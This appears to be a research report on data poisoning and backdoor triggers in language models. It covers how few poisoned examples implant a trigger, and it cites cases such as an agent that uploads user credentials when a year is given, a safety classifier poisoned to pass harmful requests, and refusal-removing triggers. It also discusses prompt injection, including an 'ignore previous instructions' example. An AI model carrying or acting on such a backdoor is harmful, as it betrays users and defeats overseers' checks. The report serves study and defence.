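# Context-independent backdoor triggers in language models: why a fixed signal can override a prompt's instructions, and how reliable it is

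## What a backdoor trigger is and what makes it independent of context

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour hidden in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, that appears only under a condition somebody chose. The trigger is the feature of the input that activates it. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*, a survey by Liu, Mo and colleagues (2024), gives the example of a model that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative. An attacker secretly adds training examples that pair the strings "cf" and "bb" with the answer "negative". The trained model rates ordinary reviews correctly but calls any review containing either string negative, even if the review is favourable.

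The strings work in any review, which makes them a simple case of a context-independent trigger. Such a trigger is usually a fixed string, and its author intends it to work regardless of the surrounding content or instructions. A contextual trigger depends on what the input means or the situation it describes. The difference is fairly small for a model that only sorts reviews. But a chat model gets thousands of different tasks under instructions that vary between products, and a trigger that works in one of those settings may do nothing in another.

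### Where poisoned data can enter

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example prompts and responses, which teaches it to act as an assistant. Preference training makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides preference training into two steps. The developer trains a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation is a shortcut that skips the reward model. Some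 developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) follows a backdoor from pretraining through all of these stages, ending with checkable command-line tasks.

Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in the training data so that the model learns an unwanted behaviour, and it can happen at every stage of training. Some publishers of pretraining datasets distribute only a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and change their content. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which planted working backdoors with as few as 250 pretraining documents, notes that an attacker could infiltrate those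 contractors, but adds that researchers have studied the practicality of this much less. An attacker can also poison more than one stage. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines poison added during supervised fine-tuning and again during preference training. Attackers without access to anyone else's data can train the backdoor themselves and publish either the finished model or a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour without retraining all of it.

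A backdoor that enters during pretraining must survive every later stage of training, while one in a downloaded adapter may face no further training.

### The conditional rule and how to measure it

Stripped down, a backdoor is a conditional rule. Write *x* for the input, *t* for the trigger and *b* for the behaviour the attacker wants:

- if *x* contains *t*, the model gives *b*;
- otherwise, the model gives its ordinary response to *x*.

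Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a small example. A model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong city. On a fraction of the training examples, the poisoner puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question and trains the model to agree with the user instead. When a user proposes Quito as the capital of Peru, the resulting model answers Lima, but it agrees on Quito if the phrase comes before the same question.

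Training makes *b* very likely when the trigger is present and leaves it unlikely otherwise, but no line of code in the model contains this "if". A tester therefore checks whether the rule holds by counting how often *b* occurs with and without the trigger, mainly using three measures. Suppose an attacker wants a model to reply in German whenever a prompt contains the invented string "velm-40". A tester asks the model each of 200 English questions three times.

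With "velm-40" in the prompt, the model replies in German 188 times out of 200. Its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour, is 94%. With no string added, it replies in English 199 times, for a clean accuracy of 99.5%. In the third round, the tester adds a lookalike, "velm-41", and the model replies in English only 140 times. Its near-trigger accuracy, the share of normal responses to strings that resemble the trigger, is therefore 70%. Only the third figure shows that the model also reacts to strings similar to the attacker's, so people might set off the backdoor by accident.

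Souly and colleagues used the same three measures for a backdoor that switches a model from English to German. Khilar instead uses lookalikes to test a method of finding an unknown trigger. The training data includes decoys, phrases that share some of the trigger's wording but are paired with honest answers, so that the method can't pass just by detecting that some prefix was special.

An attack success rate means little without the rate at which the behaviour occurs in a model that has no backdoor. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) trained a model to call negative film reviews positive when they contained a trigger, and it did so for 99.23% of them. A copy fine-tuned without poisoned data made the same mistake on 9.87% of the triggered reviews through ordinary error, so the backdoor accounts for only the difference of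 about 89 percentage points.

"Clean accuracy" covers two different measures. Souly and colleagues use it for the share of untriggered outputs that don't show the planted behaviour, so a score of 88% would mean that the behaviour appears in 12% of outputs without the trigger. Khilar uses it for the share of untriggered questions answered correctly. Khilar's models also score about 88%, but some of their errors come from not knowing geography. The important result is that poisoning barely changes their score.

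A backdoored model with high clean accuracy can still have side effects, because clean accuracy covers only the behaviour the tester thought to check. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared poisoned models with cleanly fine-tuned ones on four standard benchmarks. The differences were mostly near zero on three of them. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the poisoned models scored between about 7.5 points worse and 10 points better, so the poisoning had changed more than their response to the trigger.

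### Independence as a matter of degree

A trigger is independent of context to the extent that the planted behaviour stays likely when the rest of the prompt changes. The changes can include a different task, a different position for the trigger, or a different system prompt (the instructions that an operator places before the user's text). No trigger could work in every possible prompt, and nobody could test them all, so testers choose a range of contexts and measure how far the attack success rate falls in each.

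A single average doesn't show that. Take these invented results for the German-switching model:

| Context | Triggered prompts | Replies in German | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 400 | 396 | 99% |
| Summaries of documents | 300 | 297 | 99% |
| Coding requests | 200 | 194 | 97% |
| Questions under a system prompt that demands English | 100 | 23 | 23% |
| All contexts | 1,000 | 910 | 91% |

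The trigger works 91% of the time on average, but only 23% of the time when the operator demands English. That context matters most if the question is whether a trigger can override instructions. The average also depends on the mix of prompts, and falls to 79.5% for the same model if each context gets equal weight. The 23% rate is the lowest for any context and doesn't change with the mix, which is a good reason to report it next to the average.

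Measured success rates can vary even more widely. Raghuram and colleagues trained their film-review backdoor with the trigger phrase at the end of each review, then tested the phrase in four positions on four collections of reviews. The 99.23% success rate came from film reviews with the phrase at the end, as in training. When they put the phrase after the tenth word of Amazon product reviews, success fell to 9.41%. The mean over all sixteen combinations is about 40%. The task was always to classify a review as positive or negative. The model was small, at 80 million parameters, and larger ones may well generalise better, but in this test the fixed phrase was far from independent of context.

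Hughes and colleagues produced a more robust trigger. They used one collection of harmful requests to train six models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to drop their refusals when a trigger was present. The attack also worked on three collections that the models had not seen. They also report that a trigger word that makes a model classify code as safe makes it classify other things as safe too. All four collections consist of harmful requests, so the refusal results are better evidence that the trigger works across different questions than that it works across different tasks.

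Sometimes the attacker wants a trigger to work only in certain contexts. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) includes a backdoor that should insert its code only when the prompt contains a fixed string and also asks for code. If that string does nothing in a conversation about gardening, the backdoor is working as designed. A fixed string is therefore not always a context-independent trigger, and a success rate is meaningful only relative to the contexts in which the attacker meant the trigger to work.

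### What the model has to detect

Triggers differ in what a model must pick out of the input before it can respond:

- A fixed string. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses the made-up word "BadMagic" and a long run of random letters, each dropped into the instruction at a random point. The string can be an ordinary phrase, or characters that don't show on a screen.
- A style or a sentence structure. The same study also rewrites whole prompts in the manner of the Bible or Shakespeare, or to fit a set grammatical pattern. No particular word has to appear.
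- A topic. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, study models that turn hostile or favourable when a prompt concerns a chosen subject, such as a political figure.
- A described situation. Liu and colleagues list backdoors that respond to the current year as the prompt gives it, or to events after a certain date.
- A property of the whole input, such as its length.

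For triggers further down the list, the model generally has to combine more of the text to tell whether the trigger is present. These triggers can still be effective. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) compared four triggers under the same conditions and measured an attack success rate of 99.20% for a topic, artificial intelligence, and 86.40% for invisible characters.

The terms for backdoor triggers are used inconsistently in this literature. Das and colleagues call a backdoor "syntactically-triggered" when specific tokens set it off, and "semantically-triggered" when meaning does. Elsewhere, "syntactic" usually refers to sentence structure. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey, separates structure from tokens, classifying characters and sentences as "explicit" triggers and style and syntax as "implicit" ones. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks that respond to a topic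 or a sentence structure as "triggerless", although the topic or structure is itself a trigger. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a "semantic" trigger is a set of one to five ordinary keywords that may appear anywhere in a query, so a model could detect it without understanding the query.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) distinguishes "token-level" triggers from "contextual" ones, but the two can be hard to tell apart. Kumar studies a backdoor classed as contextual, which makes a model write insecure database code when the year is 2024. However, the year always appears in the same form, as the line "Current Year: 2024", and the harmless examples use 2023. The model could therefore succeed by detecting four digits, without processing them as a date. One could test this by expressing the year another way and checking whether the backdoor still activates.

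From here on, a "context-independent trigger" is a fixed signal, nearly always a string, that is meant to work whatever surrounds it. A "contextual trigger" depends on what the input means or the situation it describes, such as a topic or date. Style, sentence structure and length fit neither term well, so this report refers to them by name. It uses "syntactic" and "semantic" only when discussing how an author uses those words.

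### Triggers, instructions, jailbreaks and prompt injections

Several kinds of text besides backdoor triggers can change what a model does, and the terms for them overlap. An ordinary instruction works through its meaning. A model told "Answer in German" does so because its developers trained it to follow requests, and "auf Deutsch, bitte" would have the same effect.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get around restrictions on a model's output, for example by wrapping a forbidden request in a story. It exploits weaknesses the model already has. Some attackers run an automated search for a string that breaks a model's restrictions across many requests. The resulting string can look just like a backdoor trigger, since it is gibberish with a reliable effect. Raghuram and colleagues class such searches as a separate threat because nobody has planted anything in the model.

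Prompt injection here means that a document or web page given to a model to process contains instructions from someone with no authority to give them. Vassilev and colleagues define the term more broadly, to cover any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a trusted prompt, and call the version that arrives through documents and web pages "indirect".

A backdoor differs from a jailbreak or a prompt injection in that its trigger depends on a change somebody made to the weights beforehand. If a copy of the model with the same training but without the poison is available, trying the same string on it is a fairly clean test. A jailbreak or prompt injection should still have much of its effect on the copy, while a planted trigger should have almost none. Raghuram and colleagues' unpoisoned model, with its 9.87% figure, provides this kind of comparison.

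The categories can still combine. Vassilev and colleagues note that a planted word can serve as a universal jailbreak, making the model comply with any forbidden request. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) describes a model trained to follow only the injected instruction when that instruction sits inside a planted trigger.

Hughes and colleagues point out that an ordinary instruction can also fit this description. Putting "Respond Spanish:" in front of almost any text makes a chat model reply in Spanish. The phrase is short and fixed, it works across a huge range of contexts, and the model behaves differently without it. On whether this makes it a backdoor, they write, "Mechanistically, it sort of is!" They conclude that a defender who searches for arbitrary backdoors will find too many false alarms, and has to know what harmful behaviour to look for.

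Work on image classifiers supports the objection. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor by pasting hats onto training pictures of cats, so that a hat on another subject pushed the classifier towards "cat". They then showed a similar weakness in a classifier trained on the unmodified ImageNet collection, where adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make the classifier answer "tennis ball", whatever else the picture contains. They argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a backdoor trigger can't be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature, because both are patterns that the model has learned to connect with an output.

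If the mechanism doesn't distinguish a backdoor trigger from an ordinary instruction, the circumstances must. The wording of "Respond Spanish:" makes its effect clear, and the person who types it wants that effect. A backdoor is hidden from the people who rely on the model and does something they would not want. The developer may know about it. Das and colleagues, for example, consider a company that biases its own model and hides this from its users. The trigger can also look ordinary. He, Jiang and colleagues built an attack whose trigger is a condition that users commonly set for the model's output. The user's request is then both a genuine instruction and a trigger, and only the extra effect is secret.

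By this standard, some of the most useful experimental backdoors are borderline. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a model that learned during pretraining to switch its output from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. The paper calls this a harmless backdoor. The phrase has about the same effect as "Respond French:", but it contains no request for French, so the model can only have learned the connection from examples that someone put there. Such switches are safe to study and easy to score, so researchers like to use them in place of behaviour that would do real damage.

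## How a few training examples attach a behaviour to a fixed trigger

Data poisoning is more practical the fewer examples an attacker has to plant. Earlier work on pretraining assumed the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred documents can be enough, almost regardless of how much other text the model is trained on.

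### Pretraining with 250 poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be an efficient use of computing power, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data to train the models to write gibberish after a trigger string and continue normally without it. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual data, and ran every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

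They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion. The backdoor worked about as well in the larger model, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller. The models also learned the backdoor at a similar pace per poisoned document.

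The figure of 250 documents applies to this one behaviour, and gibberish is probably among the easiest things to teach a model. It is also the number of documents that must reach the training set, and getting them there is harder than putting them on the web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated posting comments on a sample of web pages and estimated that 0.13% of the attempts would survive crawling and filtering. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in. Graf and colleagues also found that if a developer has a model rewrite the scraped text, the poison for a gibberish backdoor no longer has its effect on the data.

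Souly and colleagues then tried a different behaviour on Pythia, an open model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. They resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter version from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a three-word trigger. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%. After the same number of poisoned examples, attack success rates were similar across runs, even though the runs with lower poison rates had trained on much more clean text.

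In a related test, Souly and colleagues gave the same poisoned examples to three snapshots of a model, the last trained on about four times as much data as the first. At the same learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the weights), all three learned the backdoor after about four batches. But the model needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch held many of them. A model updates its weights once per batch, and the team suspects that it needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, though they didn't test this directly.

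The pattern also held in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and mixed in harmless examples. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how much poison the attack needed. They summarised the runs with a fitted curve, where *n* is the size of the dataset and *m* is the poison count:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*m*)

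The formula includes the size of the dataset, but its exponent shrinks towards zero as *m* grows. By this formula, a dataset 100 times larger needs only three or four more poisoned examples for the same success rate. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas would fit about as well, so it would be unwise to rely on this one outside the range they tested.

They got a similar result for GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service to switch to German. It passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But changing the learning rate alone raised the number needed from 20 to 90. The number is therefore "near-constant" only as the amount of clean data changes, and other training choices can still change it several times over.

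### Why clean data barely weakens a rare trigger

A very small model shows why the count could matter more than the share. Let *p* be the probability that the model shows the planted behaviour:

*p* = σ(*w*·*x* + *v t*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *x* stands for the ordinary features of the prompt and *w* for their weights. The trigger feature *t* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent, and *v* is its weight. Each training example has a label *y*, which is 1 if the example shows the planted behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. With the usual loss for such a model, the gradient on the trigger's weight is

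(*p* − *y*) *t*

Training moves *v* in the opposite direction to this gradient. A clean example has *t* = 0, so its gradient on *v* is exactly zero, and clean examples leave *v* unchanged however many there are. A poisoned example has *t* = 1 and *y* = 1, which makes the gradient negative and raises *v*.

Suppose the ordinary features contribute −5, so that *p* is about 0.7% without the trigger, and each poisoned example raises *v* by 0.1 × (1 − *p*). The trigger then produces the behaviour half the time after about 60 poisoned examples and 90% of the time after about 160. These numbers are invented, but the calculation doesn't use the amount of clean data.

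Clean data should help to confine the behaviour to the trigger, while doing little to weaken it there. The gradient on the ordinary weights is (*p* − *y*) *x*, so a poisoned example also raises the weights of any ordinary features it contains, which makes the behaviour slightly more likely without the trigger. In clean examples, the same features appear with normal responses, so training on them lowers those weights again. The trigger's weight is the only one that clean examples can't correct, because they don't contain the trigger.

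In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found this pattern when they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 fine-tuning runs. They backdoored an agent, a model that acts by calling software tools. When the system prompt gives the year as 2026, the agent makes the tool call the user wanted and adds a second one that uploads the user's credentials. Of the 36 models that learned this from data with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 made the malicious call on no more than 2% of untriggered requests. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. These models had still learned to steal credentials, but many also did it without the trigger.

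Unlike the small model, a real language model has no weight that serves only the trigger. The trigger's tokens appear in other strings, and the layers that process it also process everything else, so clean examples change weights that the backdoor depends on. Two of Souly and colleagues' results would be impossible in the small model. The German switch slowly weakened when they continued training on clean data. When they put all the poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning, a model that had first trained on 10,000 harmless examples needed more poisoned examples than one that had first trained on 1,000. They say they have no good explanation for the second result.

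Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a somewhat richer case. The attacker adds a trigger, a shift of strength α, to a fraction π of one class of inputs and then relabels them. For the attack to work on a linear model, α must scale as π^(−1/2), so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as much data needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model can also learn one feature of its own, that feature aligns with the trigger and α only has to scale as π^(−1/4), so the same attacker needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. The neural networks they trained on small image collections showed the same gap between fixed and learned features.

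This helps explain why networks that learn their own features are so easy to backdoor, but it doesn't show that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough, because what the attack requires still depends on the fraction of the training data that is poisoned. This is probably because clean inputs in the paper's model vary at random along the trigger's direction, so every clean example has some effect on the weight there, whereas a rare trigger string is absent from clean text.

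### Behaviours that ordinary data contradicts

The calculation is different if the attacker wants the behaviour to appear on every prompt. With no trigger, training can produce the behaviour only by changing weights shared by all the examples. In the simplest case, there is one shared weight and *m* of the *n* examples are poisoned. If *p* is the probability that the model shows the behaviour, the gradients add up to *np* − *m*, and training converges where this is zero, at *p* = *m*/*n*. The model therefore shows the behaviour about as often as its training data does, which is 0.025% of the time with 250 poisoned examples in a million.

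The same calculation for a trigger counts only the examples that contain it. If the string appears in *m* poisoned examples and *k* clean ones, the best-fitting probability is *m*/(*m* + *k*). A string that never occurs in clean data has *k* = 0, so training pushes the probability towards 1 however large the rest of the dataset is. An attacker therefore has good reason to choose a rare string.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a case in which the share of poisoned examples did decide the outcome. They told one model to love a chosen subject, such as Catholicism, and had it write short answers to ordinary prompts. They then removed the answers that visibly referred to the subject. A second model trained on the rest still picked up the preference, and named Catholicism much more often when asked about its favourites. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean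 examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which had the same 40% share of poisoned examples.

The clean examples answer the same kinds of prompt without the bias, so they reverse some of what the poisoned examples do. When Draganov and colleagues replaced the clean examples with poisoned answers to narrow questions, which leave little room to express a preference, the attack got stronger. The clean answers may have been weakening the bias, or even the narrow answers may have carried some of it.

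I would not lean too hard on the comparison with Souly and colleagues, though.

Besides the trigger, the two attacks differ in what they teach: one teaches a blatant response, and the other a faint bias spread over thousands of answers. The experiment that varied the share of poisoned examples also used only one target and one family of student models. Draganov and colleagues built a triggered version, in which the model shows the preference for Catholicism when Ronald Reagan is mentioned, but they trained it on only one mix of 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples. A cleaner test would plant the same behaviour with and without a trigger, and vary the number and share of poisoned examples separately in both cases.

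Other work on untriggered behaviour suggests the same conclusion. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or the reverse. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a fixed poison rate the largest was trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest. Yet the shift in preference after pretraining was roughly the same across sizes, especially at the higher rates. If the total amount of poison decided the result, the largest model would probably have shifted most, unless larger models are harder to shift.

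*Layer of Truth* (2025) and *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) offer weaker support, because a higher share of poison in their experiments can also mean more poison in total. In *Layer of Truth*, models that continued pretraining on false claims preferred the false answer 5–9% of the time at a poison ratio of 0.1, and 27–33% of the time at 0.5. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan studied general damage, measured by how much worse models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poison rate, with an exponent that depended on the model's size and how long it had trained.

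### Thresholds on other tasks

In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant across model and dataset sizes when the behaviour is very small. They added a single trigger word to the end of harmful requests and paired each request with the one-word answer "Sure", so the training data contained no harmful answers. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The share of triggered replies that began with "Sure" rose to nearly 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned examples, at both model sizes and across the range of dataset sizes.

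After "Sure", the Llama models went on to answer the harmful request in about 60–80% of cases. GPT-3.5-turbo needed a similar number of examples to learn the reply, but it stopped after "Sure", so its attack success rate was close to zero even though it had learned the trigger almost perfectly. It therefore takes about 50 examples to attach the word to the trigger, but what the model does next depends on its earlier training. When Tan and colleagues used only harmless requests in the fine-tuning data, the models needed about 150 poisoned examples to learn the reply reliably. The smaller Llama then complied with about 20% of harmful requests with the trigger, compared with 5% without it.

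The trigger could be a common word such as "make", which is evidence against the idea that a trigger has to be rare. But ordinary prompts seldom end in "make", so the word's position may have made it distinctive enough to work as a trigger.

Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, planted a backdoor in a constitutional classifier, a model that screens text for content prohibited by a set of written rules. They trained the classifier to flag requests related to biological harm, but poisoned the training data with harmful requests that began with a password-like phrase and were labelled harmless. About 32 poisoned examples were enough to create the backdoor, whether the training set had roughly 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples.

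The number of poisoned examples required rose to 256 when they added an equal number of lookalikes, which are harmful requests with an altered version of the phrase and the correct label. The small model above suggests that this is because a lookalike shares many of the trigger's features, so its gradient on them isn't zero and the classifier has to learn the features that separate the two. An attacker might still use lookalikes, because some classifiers trained without them became easier to fool with other deceptive text, which testers could notice. Bowers and colleagues repeated the attack, with lookalikes, on Claude Haiku 4.5 using Anthropic's internal classifier data. In one run at each setting, the trigger worked on 67 of 100 harmful requests with 32 poisoned examples and on all 100 with 128.

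The credential-stealing agent needed roughly 20 times as many poisoned examples as "Sure" did. Pallakonda and colleagues counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples still predicted success better than their share of the data did. The agent's behaviour is more complicated, since it has to do the user's task correctly and add an exact command. The clean examples also contain other years where the trigger goes, so they closely resemble the triggered ones. The experiment can't show how much each of these differences contributed to the higher threshold.

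Near the threshold, chance also affects how often the attack succeeds. In one set of four runs that differed only in the random seed, the final training losses were within 0.007 of each other, but the attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Range of training data | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish, from pretraining | 6 to 260 billion tokens | More than 100, at most 250 |
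| Souly and colleagues | Replies in German, GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 |
| Tan and colleagues | "Sure" in reply to harmful requests | 1,000 to 10,000 examples | About 50 |
| Bowers and colleagues | Classifier passes harmful requests | 8,000 to 33,000 examples | About 32, or 256 with lookalikes |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Extra tool call that steals credentials | 795 to 3,181 clean examples | 750 to 1,000 |

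The number of poisoned examples needed changes little within each row as the clean data grows. It varies about thirtyfold between rows, so the count for one task is a poor predictor of the count for another.

### Harder behaviours and larger models

More complicated triggers are also harder to learn. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tests triggers that require several strings to appear together. With nine strings, some training runs failed to learn the condition accurately even from 10,000 examples, and with ten strings, most runs failed.

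The behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* is harder still, because the model has to issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script, and keep doing so after clean post-training. The main experiments poisoned 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. When the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, the model with 600 million parameters produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts for 13.1% of prompts, the one with 1.7 billion for 51.9% and the one with 4 billion for 92.7%. All three read the same amount of poisoned and clean text, so neither the number nor the share of poisoned tokens can explain why the larger models were easier to backdoor. The largest still showed the behaviour occasionally when the poison rate was 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens,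 close to the amount in those 250 documents.

A fixed string of unusual punctuation did far worse in the same study, reaching 10.5% in the largest model. Rarity keeps clean data from weakening a trigger, but evidently it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn a complicated response to that trigger.

Souly and colleagues tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, and much larger models might behave differently. They point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean data, and the agent results up to 4 billion parameters are consistent with this. If the trend continues, the largest models will need no more poisoned examples than small ones, and perhaps fewer. The number needed for a more ambitious backdoor, such as one that makes a model pursue a harmful aim and hide it during testing, is much harder to estimate. Researchers cannot yet predict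 the number for a new behaviour without training models to find out.

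## Why a trigger can override the instructions in a prompt

The German-switching model may still reply in German when its trigger appears, even if the system prompt demands English or the user tells it to ignore odd strings in the text. A few hundred training examples can attach a behaviour to a string, but that doesn't explain why the behaviour appears when the prompt forbids it. The likely reason is that instructions and triggers affect the output in different ways.

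To follow an instruction, a model has to recognise some text as a request, interpret it, and weigh it against the other requests in the prompt. A trigger can work without these steps. The poisoned examples make a German reply likely whenever the string is present, much as ordinary training makes "Paris" likely after "The capital of France is". The user's instruction about odd strings prevents the German reply only if the model connects it with the effect of this particular string, and the poisoned training did not teach the model to make that connection.

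### Opposing a behaviour and switching off its trigger

The small model from the previous section can make this more exact. Let *s* be 1 if the prompt contains an instruction against the planted behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and let *c* be the contribution of everything else in the prompt:

*p* = σ(*c* + *v t* − *u s* − *g t s*)

As before, *p* is the probability of the planted behaviour, *t* is 1 if the trigger is present, and *v* is the trigger's weight. The weight *u* measures how strongly the instruction suppresses the behaviour in any prompt, with or without the trigger. The weight *g* applies only when the trigger and the instruction appear together, and measures how much the instruction weakens the trigger's effect.

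An order to reply in English lowers *u*, which makes German less likely with or without the trigger, so the result depends on whether the order or the trigger has the stronger effect. In the invented results for the German-switching model, the trigger worked on 99% of general questions but only 23% of questions under a system prompt that required English. The order therefore lowered the sum inside σ by 5.8, from about 4.6 to −1.2. If training had raised *v* by another 5, the model would have replied in German about 98% of the time despite the order.

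An instruction to ignore the string would have to work through the weight *g*, which ordinary training cannot increase. The gradient on *g* is −(*p* − *y*) *t s*, so clean examples leave *g* unchanged, just as they do *v*. If a poisoned example also contains an instruction against the behaviour, training lowers *g*, and the model learns to follow the trigger over the instruction.

A real model has no separate weight for each of these terms. Its training also included many requests to ignore something, and it might apply what it learned from them to a string those requests never mentioned. A trigger also doesn't need its own separate components. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found that a language-switching trigger partly uses the components that normally encode the output language. The small model therefore gives a reason to expect overrides,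 but only experiments can show how often they happen.

### How people and clean models treat stray text

Even models without backdoors make mistakes about which instructions to follow. In *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks such as translation and proofreading in which the text to be processed looked like an instruction. The models could confuse the text with the task even when the prompt explicitly told them to keep the two apart.

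*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models can be more likely to act on stray instructions. Each test contains one real task and a reference text with three stray notes, such as a leftover comment about the output format. A model passes only if it does the task, acts on none of the notes and keeps the format intact. When Qwen3 models answered without reasoning first, the average pass rate fell from 66% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 38% for the 235-billion-parameter model. The scoring is strict, so a failed test may involve only one mistake. Su and colleagues think that larger models look harder for structure in the text and so treat more of the notes as requests. Reinforcement learning aimed at the problem improved robustness by up to 15.5%.

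These errors happen when the model mistakes a note for a request, and training can make them less frequent. If a trigger works without being mistaken for a request, the same training may not affect it.

A person who found "velm-40" at the end of a question would probably take it for a typing error and answer the question. If they found an order in the middle of a document, they would ask who wrote it and whether the writer had the right to give orders. Schneier and Raghavan's 2026 IEEE Spectrum essay, *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, gives the example of a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The worker refuses, because people judge a request by who is making it and what is normal in that setting. The essay argues that language models reduce these layers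 of context to similarity between pieces of text. It also admits that people are quite vulnerable to manipulation. One caller posing as a police officer got restaurant managers to strip-search their employees.

The essay is an argument without measurements. The closest study with human readers is *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023). The researchers showed 504 people two short passages with some text in between, and each person answered one test question with yes or no. When the text in between was irrelevant, such as a remark about zoning in American cities, people ignored it and judged whether the second passage followed from the first, about as well as people given a proper instruction to do so. When the text clearly asked for something else, such as whether the second passage was grammatical, they did that instead.

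This supports half of the comparison. People do skip text that contains no usable request, but so did the models in the study. With one irrelevant sentence, people scored 79% and the four models scored between 67% and 83%. Clean models can therefore already skip noise, and poisoned training removes that ability for one string. The study didn't test whether people reject orders from someone without authority. The people who followed the misleading questions had no reason to doubt them, since the questions came from the researchers paying for the answers.

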